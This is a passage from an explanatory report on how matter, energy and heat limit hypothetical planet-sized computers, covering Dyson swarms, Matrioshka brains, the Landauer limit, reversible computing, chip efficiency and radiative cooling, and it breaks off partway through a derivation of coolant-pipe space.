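# How matter and energy limit planet-sized computers and other very large engineered systems

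## The question and the quantities it turns on

A planet-sized computer is a hypothetical machine that turns a planet's worth of matter, or more, into hardware that stores and processes information. Physicists, futurists and novelists have discussed such machines since the 1930s, mostly to ask how far a technological civilisation could go before the laws of nature stopped it. Most of the physics is ordinary, such as gravity, the speed of light and the rate at which a warm surface loses heat. The question here is what would stop a machine the size of a planet from doing more.

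A machine of that kind needs several things at once, and extra supplies of one do not make up for a lack of another. For example, a small factory might use 2 kilograms of steel and 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity for each bracket, and receive 1,000 kilograms of steel and 300 kilowatt-hours a day. It can make 300 brackets a day, which leaves 400 kilograms of steel unused. More steel would not raise output, but a little more electricity would. Electricity is therefore the *binding constraint*, the only limit that, if relaxed slightly, would let the system do more. Once the electricity supply passes 500 kilowatt-hours a day, steel becomes the binding constraint, because there is only enough of it for 500 brackets. A press that needed only 0.6 kilowatt-hours per bracket would let the factory reach 500 brackets without any more electricity, so the binding constraint depends on the design as well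 as on the supplies.

### Three designs and their history

Most of the discussion concerns three imagined machines. A *Jupiter brain* is a compact computer of planetary size or larger, kept compact so that signals can cross it quickly. A *Dyson swarm* is a large number of separate orbiting collectors that together capture much of a star's light, for computing or for anything else. A *Matrioshka brain*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a set of nested shells around a star, each computing with the waste heat of the shell inside it. (Waste heat is the energy a system has used and must pass to its surroundings as heat.)

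The swarm is the oldest of the three in the scientific literature. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1960) proposed a way to find alien civilisations that had no interest in sending signals. He assumed that an industrial species keeps growing until it is limited by its supply of matter and energy. For our solar system, he took these limits to be the mass of Jupiter and the Sun's entire output. Growth of 1 percent a year would multiply population and industry by a trillion (10¹²) in about 3,000 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer 2 to 3 metres thick, enough for living space and machinery. The layer would absorb starlight and re-emit the energy as infrared radiation, which telescopes could look for. Dyson also allowed that a species might run short of accessible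 matter before it could use all of its star's light.

Many readers pictured a solid shell. The astronomer Jason Wright (2020) recounts that Dyson replied to letters about the paper by calling a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible" and describing a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits. The name "Dyson sphere" stuck anyway, and Wright traces its first use in the literature to Nikolai Kardashev in 1964. In a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), Dyson called the idea "a little joke". He also credited it to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), in which rings of artificial worlds surround the stars. Anders Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* names an earlier forerunner, J. D. Bernal, who imagined stars "turned into efficient heat engines" and hollow colonies built from asteroids.

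Dyson's 1960 paper describes a place to live and doesn't mention computers. The extension to computers came largely from the extropians, a circle of technological optimists who argued on a mailing list in the 1990s. In a comment at Roots of Progress, a founder of the Extropy Institute, which ran the list, recalls that two graduate students with no money started the organisation. He or she also recalls that the novelist Charles Stross drew on years of reading the list for *Accelerando*. It is uncertain who coined "Jupiter brain". In a post of August 1999, Sandberg traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had talked of converting the mass of Jupiter into hardware to run copies of himself. Robert Bradbury replied the same day that Henson claimed no ownership of it and that Perry Metzger had probably used the term first, on the private list, whose files few people could check. By December Sandberg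 was crediting Metzger too.

In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (July 1999), Bradbury called the Jupiter brain obsolete because an object the size of Jupiter could not use all the power of a star without melting, and a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through itself. He instead proposed nested shells, which he named Matrioshka brains. He estimated that they could use 80 to 90 percent of a star's energy, while a single shell might use about 30 percent. The post does not show how he arrived at those percentages. His longer *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) has separate headings for limits of power, size, material, longevity and thought.

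*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg 1999) is the fullest treatment of the physics from this circle. It grew partly out of the same conversations. Sandberg credits an unnamed poster on the list in 1995 with the argument that a machine gets hotter as it gets bigger, because its volume grows faster than its surface.

### Energy, power and entropy

Three pairs of ideas are easy to run together in this subject, and each mistake changes the answer.

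*Energy and power.* Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used. Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart would require about 10³⁷ joules. The Sun radiates that much energy in 800 years, but at humanity's current rate of energy use, the job would take more than a million times the present age of the universe.

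*Stocks and flows.* Fuel is a stock, a fixed total that a machine can use quickly or slowly. Sunlight is a flow, which arrives at a set rate, and any light that isn't collected is lost. A stock therefore limits the total energy a machine can use over its lifetime, while a flow limits its power. Matter is also a stock, but unlike fuel it remains after use, so a memory chip can be used again. Cooling behaves like a flow, because a surface at a given temperature can shed only a limited number of watts.

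*Energy and the capacity to shed entropy.* Energy is conserved, so a computer that draws 100 watts from the wall gives off 100 watts of heat. It also produces entropy, which it has to release to its surroundings.

Sandberg defines entropy as the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in, given what an observer can see of it from outside. Ten coins that all lie heads up have one possible arrangement, while ten coins shaken under a cloth have 1,024 and therefore a higher entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the world cannot fall. A person or a machine can turn all ten coins back to heads only if entropy rises by at least as much somewhere else.

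Machines usually get rid of entropy by releasing heat. An amount of heat *Q* that leaves at temperature *T*, measured in kelvins above absolute zero, carries away entropy equal to *Q*/*T*, so each joule carries away more entropy when it leaves at a lower temperature. The Earth, for example, sends almost exactly as much energy back to space as it absorbs from the Sun. But sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvins, while the Earth's own radiation leaves at about 254 kelvins (EclipseWise, *Mercury Fact Sheet*). The outgoing energy therefore carries more than twenty times as much entropy as the incoming energy, and weather and living things depend on that difference.

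A machine needs a way to shed heat as well as a supply of energy. A computer inside a perfect vacuum flask, with an endless supply of fuel, would soon overheat. Computing itself can generate heat, because erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount, called the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature.

### The budgets

The rest of this report relies on the figures below. The planets' masses come from a University of Rochester table. The sunlight reaching the Earth is calculated by multiplying the area of a disc with the Earth's radius by 1,367.6 watts per square metre, the EclipseWise figure for a surface facing the Sun at the Earth's distance. Human power use was 1.8 × 10¹³ watts in 2013, according to a reader's note on Dyson's paper, and growth since then brings it to roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts.

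| Budget | Amount | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | stock | University of Rochester |
| Mass of the Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | stock | University of Rochester |
| Solar-system matter outside the Sun, without hydrogen and helium | about 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg | stock | Sandberg |
| Mass of Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg | stock | University of Rochester |
| Present human power use | about 2 × 10¹³ W | flow | reader's note on Dyson, rounded up |
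| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | flow | calculated from EclipseWise |
| Output of the Sun | about 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | flow | Sandberg's FAQ |

The third row is the least certain number in the table. Jupiter alone has eleven times that mass, but it is nearly all hydrogen and helium, which make poor building material. Dyson counted the whole planet, while Sandberg's FAQ counts only about 3 percent of it, assuming a rocky core. More than half of Sandberg's total comes from Uranus and Neptune, where he assumes that 50 to 70 percent of the mass is usable. He calls these rough estimates, and a different assumption about Jupiter's core alone could change the total by a fifth. Mercury, Venus, the Earth, the Moon, Mars and the asteroids together contribute only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms. The total combines all the heavier elements, so a design that needs a particular one, such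 as carbon, has much less to work with. The excluded hydrogen could fuel fusion reactors, so it belongs in the energy budget, as a stock, rather than in the matter budget.

Humanity has far more room to grow in power than in matter. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and humanity uses about a ten-thousandth of what the Earth intercepts. The Sun's total output is about 2 × 10¹³ times present use, while all the heavier elements outside the Sun have 28 times the mass of the Earth. That is a little under half a kilogram of heavier elements for every watt of the Sun's output. This ratio alone doesn't determine which runs out first, because that also depends on how many kilograms a machine needs to use a watt.

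### Sandberg's four factors

Sandberg groups the physical limits on large computers under four headings. The first is *density*, because memory cells and processors are made of atoms or other particles and take up space. The second is *speed*, because a switch takes time to flip. In hardware made of molecules, flipping faster than about 10¹⁵ times a second involves more energy than the chemical bonds can withstand. The third is *communication delay*, because no signal travels faster than light. The fourth is *energy supply*, which for Sandberg includes removing heat. Reversible computing, which avoids destroying information, avoids part of this last limit, but even a reversible machine must use energy to correct errors and interact with the outside world.

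Limits on density and speed together rule out an ever more powerful single processor, so designers turn to many processors working in parallel. A compact machine has short signal delays and is easy to supply with energy, but it is hard to cool. Spreading the machine around a star makes it easy to cool, but signals then take a long time to travel between its parts.

Sandberg measures this delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the system by the time of one processing step. The ratio is about 1 for a human brain, about 4 × 10¹⁰ for a diamond-like sphere of 9,000 kilometres' radius whose switches flip in a trillionth of a second, and about 7 × 10¹⁴ for a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A processor that needed data from the far side of such a machine would wait billions of steps or more. Delay does not fit the factory example well, because there is no supply to increase.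 Extra matter and power do not raise the speed of light, so the available remedies are a smaller machine or a division of labour in which most of the work stays local, as Sandberg thinks it does in the brain.

Sandberg also lists what would limit three example machines. The availability of carbon, the strength of diamond and the need to stay cool would limit the diamond-like sphere. Matter and the energy that can be extracted from the Sun would limit the swarm. Initial mass and the strength of nuclear bonds would limit a far more speculative body of ultra-dense matter. He doesn't say which limit each machine would reach first, and working that out would take a calculation for each design and task.

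Sandberg cautions that physics may not be the binding limit, and this caveat applies to every figure above. Some problems are unsolvable by any computer, others grow too fast for any hardware, and people or machines still have to write efficient, correct software. He leaves these limits out of his calculations but grants that they might prove more fundamental than the physical ones and might make some giant computers uneconomical even where physics permits them. His concern seems justified. Suppose a task is to check every possible selection from a list, so that each added item doubles the work. With the same time and the same energy per step, a computer running on the Sun's entire output could handle a list only 44 items longer than one running on all the power humanity uses today.

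## How much energy a computation must use

The number of steps a computer can run on a given amount of energy depends on how much heat each step releases. Physics sets a minimum only for steps that destroy information. Current chips release far more heat than that minimum, so better hardware could run many more steps on the same energy.

### The cost of erasing a bit

An *erasure* is a step that destroys one bit of information, so that nobody can recover the earlier state from the later one. The standard example is setting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that every erasure must release some heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the amount from a memory cell with two states, in contact with surroundings at temperature *T*:

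1. Before the reset, the cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Its entropy is *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693.
2. After the reset, the cell certainly holds 0. Only one state is possible, so its entropy is zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2.
4. Since heat *Q* carries entropy *Q*/*T*, *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2.

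The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, and 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 kelvins. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature and thirty times as many at 10 kelvins. The limit does not depend on the memory cell's material or design.

The physicist Seth Lloyd explains the limit another way in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. The machine either only moves it to another readable bit or releases it into the random motion of molecules, as heat.

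The limit applies only to steps that lose information. Lloyd recalls that John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release *kT* ln 2 of energy, which turned out to be false. An unreliable reset requires less energy than a perfect one because it destroys less information. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the minimum is *kT*[ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]. At 95 percent success, that is about 71 percent of the minimum for a perfect reset.

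### Experimental tests

The limit went untested for about fifty years. According to the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), physicists first needed ways to calculate heat from the recorded path of a single particle and to apply forces they chose to it. The first test came in 2012, and Bérut and colleagues describe it in detail in their 2015 paper.

The team stored one bit in the position of a glass bead 2 micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second created two traps about a micrometre apart, one for 0 and one for 1. At high laser power, the energy barrier between the traps was more than 8 *kT* (*kT* is the typical energy of random thermal motion), and the bead would have stayed on its side for about 50 minutes. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to about 2.2 *kT*, moved the container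 so that the water dragged the bead towards the 0 side, and raised the barrier again.

The average heat fell as the procedure took longer. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.72 *kT* for an infinitely slow erasure, close to the theoretical limit of 0.693 *kT*. A ten-second erasure released about twice the limit. The limit holds only on average. Some individual runs released less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules did part of the work.

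Other groups have since tested different kinds of memory. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, used tiny magnets because they are closer to a practical device than a bead in water. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a microscopic beam that bends to one side for 0 and to the other for 1. Slow erasures of the beam, lasting about a fifth of a second, came within 1 percent of the limit.

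DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, does worse. It stores each bit as electric charge on a capacitor. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, counted single electrons moving in and out of a silicon DRAM cell at 300 kelvins. Erasing a bit released more heat than the Landauer limit even with effectively unlimited time, and the excess grew as the erasure became more reliable.

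The cause is that a capacitor has only one resting charge, which the control voltage can only shift, whereas the bead had two resting places, one for each value of the bit. A cell that holds a definite 0 or 1 is therefore out of balance when the erasure begins, and charge rushes in or out and releases heat. Slower operation doesn't prevent this. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint in much of modern electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors. Reaching the Landauer limit would then require a different kind of memory cell.

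### Energy that must be present

The *Margolus-Levitin bound*, named after the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, limits how fast a system can compute with a given amount of energy. A system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy takes at least *h*/(4*E*) to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof that a quantum system with average energy *E* above its ground state needs a time *t* of at least *h*/4*E* to reach a fully distinguishable state, where *h* is Planck's constant. A quantum state is a sum of components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The new state is fully distinguishable from the original when the overlap between them is zero. This overlap has two parts, a weighted sum of cosines and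 a weighted sum of sines, and both must be zero. For any *x* of zero or more, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Applying this to every component and taking the weighted sum gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, which rearranges to *t* ≥ *h*/4*E*.

The system must contain the energy but doesn't have to turn any of it into heat. Similarly, a flywheel must contain energy to spin, but with good bearings it keeps nearly all of it.

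At ordinary speeds the bound hardly matters. A switch that flips in a billionth of a second needs only 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, about 17,000 times less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. The two energies are equal when a flip takes about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Many systems cannot reach the bound at all. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all those that can, and rules out any system with some probability of being in every state open to it, such as one in equilibrium with warm surroundings.

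### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd used the Margolus-Levitin bound to calculate the maximum speed of any computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of that energy went into logic, the computer could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not change the total rate, because each would run proportionally more slowly.

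Lloyd calculated the memory from the highest entropy the kilogram could have. He treated the energy as radiation filling the litre, which gives a temperature of about 590 million kelvins and a memory of about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Adding other kinds of particle would increase the memory only slightly.

These figures are upper bounds, and Lloyd doesn't offer a design that would reach them. To use all its energy, the computer would have to convert all its matter into energy, producing a plasma that he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. He assumes perfect control over this plasma, which no known technology could provide. The computer would also have to correct errors, and it could radiate away the heat from doing so only if fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even then, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to pass through it, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

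He also estimates how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This figure is more useful for large machines, but a machine using ordinary logic still could not reach it because of the heat. If every operation erased one bit at 300 kelvins, the kilogram would release about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, some 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine running near this speed would have to avoid almost all erasures.

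### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids erasures, and with them the Landauer limit, by using different logic gates. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Three pairs of inputs give an output of 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0 alone. If all four pairs are equally likely, a gate that discards its inputs destroys 1.19 bits on average and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins.

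The Toffoli gate does the same job without losing information. It has three inputs, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if *X* and *Y* are both 1. When *Z* starts at 0, its final value is *X* AND *Y*:

| *X* in | *Y* in | *Z* in | *X* out | *Y* out | *Z* out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
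| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row has a different output, so the output always determines the inputs. Running the gate a second time restores the inputs. With other starting values, the same gate can invert or copy a bit, and Lloyd notes that these operations are enough to build any logical function. Each step can draw its energy from a battery and return it afterwards.

Experimental evidence supports this. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which electric charge moved across a resistor without any loss of information. The heat released was far below *kT* ln 2.

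However, the gate leaves *X* and *Y* behind. A long program would fill the computer's memory with such leftovers, and erasing them would produce heat again. In 1973, Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this. The computer runs the program forwards while recording every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which clears the record without erasing anything.

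This roughly doubles the running time and can require far more memory. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the record can grow to one entry for every step of the computation. A program with a trillion steps might need space for a trillion entries, even if the ordinary version used only a few thousand bits.

Later methods clear parts of the record along the way. Sandberg cites one that keeps running time proportional to the original time *T* and increases memory by a factor of *Tᵃ*, where *a* can be as small as the designer likes. With *a* = 0.1, a trillion-step program would need about 16 times its usual memory, apart from constant factors. Condon and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a general method that keeps both time and memory proportional to the original program's, or proved that none exists.

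### What still costs energy

Even a reversible computer has to take in data, and its memory eventually fills up. Suppose a program takes 1,000 random bits of input and runs for a million steps. Bennett's method removes the leftover data from the million steps, but discarding the input still requires erasing 1,000 bits. Some functions are easy to compute but impractically slow to invert, so the computer has to store their inputs or use energy to erase them.

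Data from outside the computer continually causes the same problem. Sandberg argues that a computer cannot count on being able to undo an observation of the outside world, because the world has changed in the meantime. A machine that took in no outside data could avoid this use of energy, but it would still need energy for repairs.

Correcting errors is also irreversible, because it turns many possible faulty states into one correct state. Suppose each bit sits in an energy well of depth *E*, which thermal motion must overcome to flip it. Sandberg's formula makes the heat from correcting *n* bits proportional to

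*n* *kT* ln 2 × exp(−*E*/*kT*).

The exponential term is the probability that a random thermal kick is strong enough to flip the bit. It falls very quickly as wells get deeper or colder. For a well of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which Sandberg gives as typical of molecular bonds, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 kelvins and 4 × 10⁻³² at 100 kelvins. Deeper wells don't make computing lose more energy, because a reversible machine can recover the energy it uses to move a bit between wells.

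The formula does not include how often these kicks occur. Atoms in molecules vibrate roughly 10¹³ times a second. At that rate, a bit in a 10⁻¹⁹-joule well would flip hundreds of times a second at room temperature. A deeper well or a colder machine would make these flips rarer. A well as deep as a carbon bond in diamond, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, would make thermal errors negligible.

Cooling does not prevent errors caused by cosmic rays or faulty design. For illustration, Sandberg assumes one such error per million bits each second. Correcting them at 10 kelvins would take about 10⁻²⁸ watts per bit, 10¹⁵ times less than erasing every bit a billion times a second at the same temperature. A reversible machine with stable memory would therefore need little energy for error correction, but it would always need some.

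### The cost of finishing on time

A reversible computer with no energy to push it forwards would also be slow, because it drifts randomly back and forth through its steps. Condon and colleagues explain that a program of *t* steps would take on the order of *t*² moves to reach its end. A million-step program would need about a trillion moves, and the computer would soon drift away from the answer again.

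Bennett proposed using a small amount of energy on each step, much less than *kT* ln 2, to keep the computation moving forwards. The total energy used still grows with the length of the program. Condon and colleagues also cite more recent arguments that careful program design can avoid this growth.

Faster erasures also use more energy. For slow erasures of duration *τ*, Barros and colleagues give the average energy used as *kT*(ln 2 + *B*/*τ*), where *B* depends on the device and is about 4 thousandths of a second for their beam. Halving the time doubles the excess over the Landauer limit, so slowing a machine down reduces the heat from each erasure.

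The formula no longer holds when the erasure is too quick for the beam to pass its heat to the surrounding air. The simplest method then uses a lot of energy and is unreliable. Barros and colleagues used machine learning to find better ways of moving the beam. For an erasure lasting about a thousandth of a second, this cut the energy to a quarter and kept failures rare. The minimum energy is still higher than for a slow erasure because the trapped heat warms the beam. This warming alone raises the minimum from *kT* ln 2 to *kT*, an increase of 44 percent.

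These results belong to *stochastic thermodynamics*, the study of small systems far from equilibrium. Condon, Wolpert and their co-authors apply it to whole circuits, using a quantity called *entropy production*. With energy measured in multiples of the Landauer limit, it is

entropy production = heat released − (entropy before − entropy after).

Here, the entropies are those of the computer's own state, measured in bits. If erasing one random bit releases 1.5 units of heat, the entropy production is 0.5. That half unit is lost for good, but the other unit is in principle recoverable. Condon and colleagues illustrate this with a single gas particle in a cylinder, which represents 1 when it is in the top half and 0 when it is in the bottom half. Slowly pushing a piston down to the halfway point erases the bit, and letting the piston slowly rise again recovers the work used to push it. But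 this also makes the bit random again, so a machine that needs the blank bit must still use the energy set by the Landauer limit.

Condon and colleagues show that a circuit's layout can affect its entropy production as much as its task does. Suppose a circuit has to check whether 1,024 random bits are all 1. It can combine the bits in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds, or it can go through the bits one at a time in 1,023 steps. They prove that entropy production grows in proportion to the number of bits in the fast arrangement but stays below a fixed amount in the slow one. Similarly, a standard sorting network releases much more heat on long lists than the lost information requires, while a different circuit can sort with no entropy production.

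These results apply to idealised circuits, and present chips lose far more energy for other reasons. But the results mean that counting erasures alone can underestimate the energy used by a computation that has to finish quickly.

### How far present chips are from the limit

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) collected typical energy figures for conventional chips. CMOS is the transistor technology used in almost all of today's processors. The last column compares each figure with the Landauer limit at 300 kelvins.

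| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation, logic only | about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | about 200 million |
| Reading or writing one bit in DRAM | about 5 × 10⁻¹² | about 1.7 billion |

Moving data takes more energy than doing arithmetic with it, because each signal has to charge a wire, and longer wires take more charge. Ho and colleagues use Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre processor in 2023, as their example of a whole chip. It performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the Landauer limit, although each operation involves many bits.

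Ho and colleagues then estimated how much more energy-efficient conventional chips could become. A transistor needs an energy barrier well above the Landauer limit to work reliably, and ordinary circuits turn most of the stored energy into heat each time they switch. They put the minimum at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, with 30 to 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation. They added the energy for charging wires, which depends on wire length and voltage, and drew random values from a plausible range for each quantity.

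The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation should take about 16 times as much energy, so this corresponds to making an H100 about 200 times more efficient. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the gain could be between 40 and 1,000 times.

Ho and colleagues also report that the efficiency of graphics processors such as the H100 had doubled about every 2.7 years over the previous 15 years. If that trend has held, the chips of 2026 are a little over twice as efficient as the H100. If it continues, conventional chips would reach the central estimate in the mid-2040s, but progress could slow well before then as the easier improvements run out.

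The estimate excludes reversible chips, which would recover much of the energy that ordinary transistors lose. Lloyd mentions that engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that release considerably less heat than conventional ones. But these chips need a substantially different design because signals have to arrive at carefully matched times. In October 2026, Condon and colleagues described reversible devices as "not yet ready for widespread use".

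### How far a fixed supply could stretch

The next table compares the H100 with several possible improvements. The third row uses Ho and colleagues' rough figure of 4,800 transistors for a 16-bit multiplier and assumes that each transistor erases one bit per operation. The last two rows assume reversible logic inside the multiplier. They count only the information lost by keeping a 16-bit result and discarding the two 16-bit inputs, which is at least 16 bits.

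| Hardware | Energy per 16-bit operation (joules) | Gain over the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 |
| Best conventional chip, central estimate | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 200 |
| 4,800 erasures at 300 kelvins | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 50,000 |
| 16 erasures at 300 kelvins | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 15 million |
| 16 erasures at 10 kelvins | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | about 460 million |

Conventional chips could therefore improve enough to do about 100 times as many operations with the same energy. At room temperature, the Landauer limit would allow about 100,000 to 10 million times as many, depending on how many bits each operation erases. Running at 10 kelvins would save further energy only if the machine could release its heat into surroundings that cold. A refrigerator that moved the heat from 10 kelvins up to 300 would release at least 30 times as much heat as it removed, which would cancel the saving.

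A fully reversible machine could use even less energy, because no fixed minimum applies to its steps. The saving would depend on how fast the machine ran, how often it made errors and how much new data it took in.

All these gains are for arithmetic, but moving data also takes energy. On the figures above, reading one bit from DRAM takes about seven times as much energy as one H100 operation. Chips limit the energy spent on this by using each piece of data many times before fetching more. No law of physics requires moving data to take so much energy, and Sandberg notes that even communication can be reversible. But a planet-sized machine that constantly sent data over long distances would gain much less than the table suggests unless communication also became more efficient.

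Improving chips to the Landauer limit at room temperature would increase the number of operations by five to seven orders of magnitude, while expanding humanity's power supply to the Sun's entire output would increase it by about 13 orders of magnitude.

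## How heat limits the size and speed of a machine

A computer's waste heat has to leave through its surface. A sphere of twice the radius has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so each square metre of surface has to pass twice as much heat. Any design that releases heat throughout its volume will therefore overheat if it grows large enough.

### The largest sphere its own surface can cool

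In empty space, a machine can lose heat only as thermal radiation. A perfectly black surface at temperature *T* radiates *σT*⁴ watts per square metre, where *σ* is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. In a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg uses this to find the largest sphere that can cool itself. The calculation needs only the machine's power density *P*, the heat it releases in watts per cubic metre:

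1. A sphere of radius *R* releases *P* × (4/3)π*R*³ watts.
2. Its surface radiates *σT*⁴ × 4π*R*² watts.
3. At a steady temperature the two are equal, so *R* = 3*σT*⁴/*P*.

Halving the power density doubles the largest radius, while doubling the temperature multiplies it by 16. The formula assumes that heat moves easily from the centre to the surface. In a solid ball it would not, and the centre would be hotter than the surface.

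Sandberg sets the temperature at 3,600 kelvins, above which he expects any material made of molecules to melt. His 1999 paper uses a more cautious 600 to 1,000 kelvins, partly because simulated carbon-nanotube gears began to fail in that range. The table shows his three cases at 3,600 kelvins and the results of the same formula at two lower temperatures. Quantum-dot logic is an experimental kind of circuit that represents bits by the positions of single electrons.

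| Hardware | Power density (W/m³) | Largest radius at 3,600 K | At 1,000 K | At 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 10⁸ | 29 cm | 1.7 mm | 0.014 mm |
| Quantum-dot logic, full speed | 6.2 × 10⁴ | about 470 m | 2.8 m | 2.2 cm |
| Human brain | 1.4 × 10⁴ | 2 km | 12 m | 10 cm |

The processor figure is rough. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Nanoelectronics* puts typical chips at close to 100 watts per square centimetre, about the same as a light bulb filament. Sandberg assumes 100 watts per cubic centimetre, which is equivalent to one such chip for every centimetre of depth. A bare surface at 300 kelvins radiates only 0.046 watts per square centimetre, about 2,000 times less than the chip releases, so even a single chip needs a fan or a coolant.

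### An Earth-sized machine

Suppose a machine has the Earth's size and mass and a surface temperature of 300 kelvins. Its surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres radiates 459 watts per square metre, or 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts in all. At the Landauer limit, this power allows about 8 × 10³⁷ bit erasures a second.

The same power, however, is only 0.0002 watts per cubic metre when divided among 1.1 × 10²¹ cubic metres. A human brain releases about 14 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the surface could cool about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of working hardware out of 6 × 10²⁴, or one part in 360 million. Spread over the surface, that hardware would be 3 centimetres thick. Cooling is therefore the binding constraint by a very wide margin, and adding hardware would not let this machine do more.

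A hotter sphere could release more heat, but still far too little to run its whole volume at the brain's power density. At 3,600 kelvins it could release 4.5 watts per cubic metre, enough to run about 1/3,000 of its volume at that density.

The figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts also holds only if no sunlight falls on the machine. A black sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would absorb 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, so it could radiate only 6 × 10¹⁶ watts of its own heat. In a reply to a reader, Sandberg suggests shading the radiating surface with a large reflector, so that the surface faces only the background of space, at about 3 kelvins.

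A colder machine needs less energy for each erasure, but its surface sheds far less heat. The Landauer limit is proportional to *T* and radiation to *T*⁴, so the number of erasures per second a surface can support is proportional to *T*³. At 4 kelvins, Sandberg's diamond-like sphere can shed only 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of ten large power stations, which limits it to 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second. Its switches could flip a trillion times a second, but each of its 5 × 10³⁷ processing nodes could erase only one bit every two days on average, so almost every step would have to be reversible.

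### Pumping the heat out

Coolant can carry heat from the interior to the surface, but the pipes take up space that could hold hardware. Sandberg's post estimates how much space they need. Let *X* be the number of watts that one square metre of pipe cross-section can carry, and let *V*(*r*) be the volume of computing matter within a distance *r* of the centre.

1. The matter inside *r* releases *PV*(*r*) watts, all of which must flow outwards through pipes.
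2. At distance *r*, the pipes therefore take up an area of *PV*/*X*.
3. The rest of the area, 4π*r*² − *PV*/*X*, is free for hardware. This is the rate at which *V* grows with *r*, so d*V*/d*r* = 4π*r*² − *PV*/*X*.

Starting from zero at the centre, the solution for a machine of radius *R* is

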